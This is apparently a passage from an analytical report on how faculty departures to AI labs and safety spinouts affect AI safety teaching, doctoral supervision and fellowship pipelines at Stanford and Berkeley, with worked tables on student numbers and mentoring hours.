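Koyejo's move to Meta is the best available test of what happens when a safety teacher leaves. In October 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety still listed him as one of four teachers of the governance course. An undated SERI list names three teachers and omits Reuel, who may have joined to cover for him or for an unrelated reason. Either way, a course with four teachers can run without one of them. A colleague would probably teach the introduction to AI, since the department can hardly drop it. His specialized autumn course on how machines learn from human preferences would be harder to cover, and a student who wanted to take it this year may not get another chance.

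Stanford also teaches less about the kind of safety that the spinouts study than the number of courses suggests. Nearly all the advanced courses on the center's list are about robots, vehicles and control systems. They teach methods that are useful for studying whether a language model deceives its users, such as how to test a system that must not fail, but few of them address that question directly. If one person who teaches about language models leaves, there may be no obvious substitute, even though the center has more than 16 affiliated professors.

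Sadigh's teaching gives some idea of what a university gains when a safety graduate becomes a professor. She graduated from Berkeley, and she teaches one course on the center's list and co-teaches another. Azalia Mirhoseini, another affiliate, worked on Claude at Anthropic before founding a research group at Stanford. She has also founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, so people move in both directions between universities and companies.

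### Teachers from outside the faculty

Students can also learn from people who work off campus. Stanford first offered a course on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, in spring 2026. One of the four instructors was Atticus Geiger, a former Stanford doctoral student who now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The course manager also came from Goodfire, according to Stanford (2026). Goodfire isn't one of the five spinouts, but the course shows how graduates who join companies can still teach at their university. Staff from Snowflake and Google teach another Stanford course, on large language models and their risks, with the computer scientist John Mitchell, according to Stanford.

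The spinouts seem to contribute less to these courses. Johnson of Transluce gave one of about 20 sessions of CS120 in 2025. A single lecture can introduce students to new research, and perhaps to an employer, but it hardly replaces a professor's course.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spent eight months preparing Introduction to ML Safety, a free course with lectures, readings and assignments. The center designed it like a university course so that universities could teach it, according to its announcement, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. The center also claimed there that no earlier course had introduced students to experimental safety research based on machine learning. It was promoting its own course, but if the claim is roughly right, universities had not been offering this training before the spinout did. A count of the courses universities have lost to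 spinouts should therefore take into account spinout courses that professors would never have taught.

Berkeley's teaching record is much thinner than Stanford's. One Berkeley course, Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety, covered both an introduction to large language models and safety, and one of its teachers put the lecture videos online, according to *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML safety*. Students can keep using the videos after a teacher has left, but they still need someone to mark their projects. The cases to check at Berkeley are Anca Dragan, who went to Google DeepMind in 2024, and Dawn Song, who went to Meta this summer. Whether colleagues took over their courses would be better evidence of lost training than either professor's job title.

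A professor can also keep teaching safety while holding a lab job. Boaz Barak taught a course on the subject at Harvard in autumn 2025 while he was on the technical staff at OpenAI. He told students about the possible conflict of interest and invited complaints, according to Harvard (2025). In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), he noted that he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily. A commenter replied that cold emails to safety researchers elsewhere often work. Such a course may favour the teacher's employer, but students can still take it.

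### One professor's missing students

Supervision is harder to replace than a course. A colleague can take over a set of lectures in a few weeks, but few colleagues have time to supervise another ten theses, and those who do may know little about the subject.

Suppose a professor admits two doctoral students a year and each stays five years, so the group has ten students. The professor then takes two years' leave and admits nobody, while the existing students finish on time.

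| Year | New students | Students in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Before leave | 2 | 10 |
| 1 (on leave) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 (on leave) | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 |

The professor admits four fewer students because of the leave, and the group doesn't recover its size until the fifth year after the professor returns. If colleagues admit two of the four, the university loses two. The field may lose fewer, because an applicant whom Berkeley turns away can study at Princeton or MIT. If one of the four finds another adviser at Berkeley, two go to other universities and one gives up on a doctorate, Berkeley loses three students and the field loses one.

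The strongest version of the drain argument is that losing these students means fewer future supervisors. If about one in six AI doctoral graduates becomes a professor, four missing students mean about 0.7 fewer professors (4 × 1/6), or 0.2 if only one of the four is lost to the field. A professor who resigns with 20 years left to teach and is never replaced would have admitted 40 students, including six or seven future professors. If the department fills the post after two years, it loses about as many students as it would from a two-year leave.

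A spinout can reduce the number of new students even if its founder stays at the university. A professor who admits one student a year instead of two admits six fewer over six years. Staff pages wouldn't show the difference, and the universities don't publish how many students each professor admits.

Supervision is also concentrated in a few groups. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has more than 30 graduate students. If all of Koyejo's doctoral students are among them, he supervises up to half of them. A two-year leave by a professor with that many students would disrupt supervision far more than an average professor's leave would.

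### Whether students still come

Departures might also put off good applicants. Gofman and Jin tested this by counting AI doctoral students who had won one of 11 prestigious fellowships within about two years of enrolling. They found 424 winners between 2010 and 2018, and detected no fall in numbers at universities that had lost AI professors. But 424 winners over nine years and 84 universities is about one per university every two years, so a modest fall would be easy to miss.

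More than 200 students applied for Stanford's interpretability course, far more than its teachers had expected. They added places but lacked the staff, project mentors and processors to add more. Naomi Saphra, who had said that academia was not hurting for students, gave one of the guest lectures. The teachers hoped to offer the course again in spring 2027.

Both campuses also have student AI safety societies, Stanford AI Alignment and the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students. These can introduce newcomers to the field and to people who work in it, but students still need advisers to supervise their theses. If societies and courses keep growing while the number of advisers doesn't, more students will compete for each place in a research group.

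Whether safety applicants still find advisers is harder to establish, because departments rarely publish how many applicants wanted to study a given subject or why they turned people down. Enrolment in a popular undergraduate course doesn't show how many students want a doctorate in the subject, since many undergraduates will have wanted only the one course. Doctoral enrolments fell nationally in 2025, but departments may have been short of money for students, so the fall isn't evidence that people had stopped applying. Still, the 200 applications suggest that if Berkeley or Stanford trains fewer safety researchers in the next few years, a lack of interested students is unlikely to be the reason.

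### Fellowships and the doctorate

Some of those students may skip the doctorate and reach a nonprofit job through a fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 people who had taken part in nine such programmes, including MATS. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 30 (4.5%) were at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

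The sample is rough. Clay found people through LinkedIn, so he missed anyone who did not post about their fellowship, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye whether a job counted as safety work. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay called the result directional. The sample also extends well beyond technical research. GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which train people mainly for policy, account for up to 192 of the 647 (30%).

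If these figures are roughly right, more than 250 of these alumni work at nonprofits, compared with five of the 16 Berkeley safety graduates, so the nonprofits must find most of their staff outside Berkeley's doctoral programme. Without the fellowships, some of the 250 might have done doctorates, and a few might have become professors. Clay said the biggest question he could not answer from his data was what the alumni would have done otherwise. Fellowships don't always replace a doctorate, since one of the nine, PIBBS, is aimed at people with doctoral training.

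Nonprofits can reply to the drain argument that they train people too, but they are short of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what safety organizations need. The interviewees said technical organizations had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired only those who could work almost alone from the start. These were impressions, and MATS benefits from demand for its training. But the finding supports the drain argument's central premise, that experienced supervisors are the scarce resource, and it comes from the side that the argument criticizes.

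Some interviewees also doubted that fellowships last long enough, since three months often wasn't enough to distinguish a researcher who could work independently from one who did well under close supervision. They found research taste the hardest skill to develop: the ability to choose a promising question, plan a project of the right size and drop what isn't working. Adam Gleave listed almost the same abilities when he recommended the doctorate.

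| | Three-month fellowship | Five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested, at six months each | None to the end | Up to ten |
| Individual mentoring | 24 hours or more, at Transluce's rate | 130 hours or more, at Gleave's minimum |
| Who chooses the question | Usually the mentor | The adviser at first, then the student |
| What it mainly offers an employer | A reference from a known safety researcher | A record of independent research |
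| Route to a faculty post | Only with a doctorate as well | Direct, or through a postdoc |

A fellowship has some advantages over a doctorate. It takes three months instead of five years, so students who dislike research find out sooner. Employers told MATS that they learned much more from people they already knew in the field than from professors' references, because every professor calls their students brilliant. A fellow also works on a current safety problem from the first week, while a doctoral student whose adviser studies something else may wait years for the chance. But about 11% of Clay's sample went on to a further fellowship, which suggests that one was not always enough to get a job.

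Nonprofits would have to expand their mentoring a great deal to replace a professor. Suppose a research lead at a nonprofit takes six fellows a year for three months each and also supervises three junior employees. The lead provides 4.5 person-years of training a year, 1.5 to the fellows (6 × 0.25) and three to the employees. A professor with ten doctoral students provides ten person-years a year. If the lead would otherwise have been that professor, the field loses more than half of the training, even though the lead takes in six fellows a year and the professor only two new students. If the lead would otherwise have joined a frontier lab and supervised only three junior employees, the field gains 1.5 person-years a year.

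Doctoral training may become even more important relative to short fellowships. MATS's interviewees expected AI agents to take over much of the work that junior researchers do now. They also expected that within two to five years organizations would want fewer people to run experiments and more who could decide which experiments to run. A three-month fellowship mostly gives practice in running them. If the interviewees are right, the nonprofits will increasingly need people who have trained for several years under a good supervisor, and will have more reason to keep enough of those supervisors on campus.
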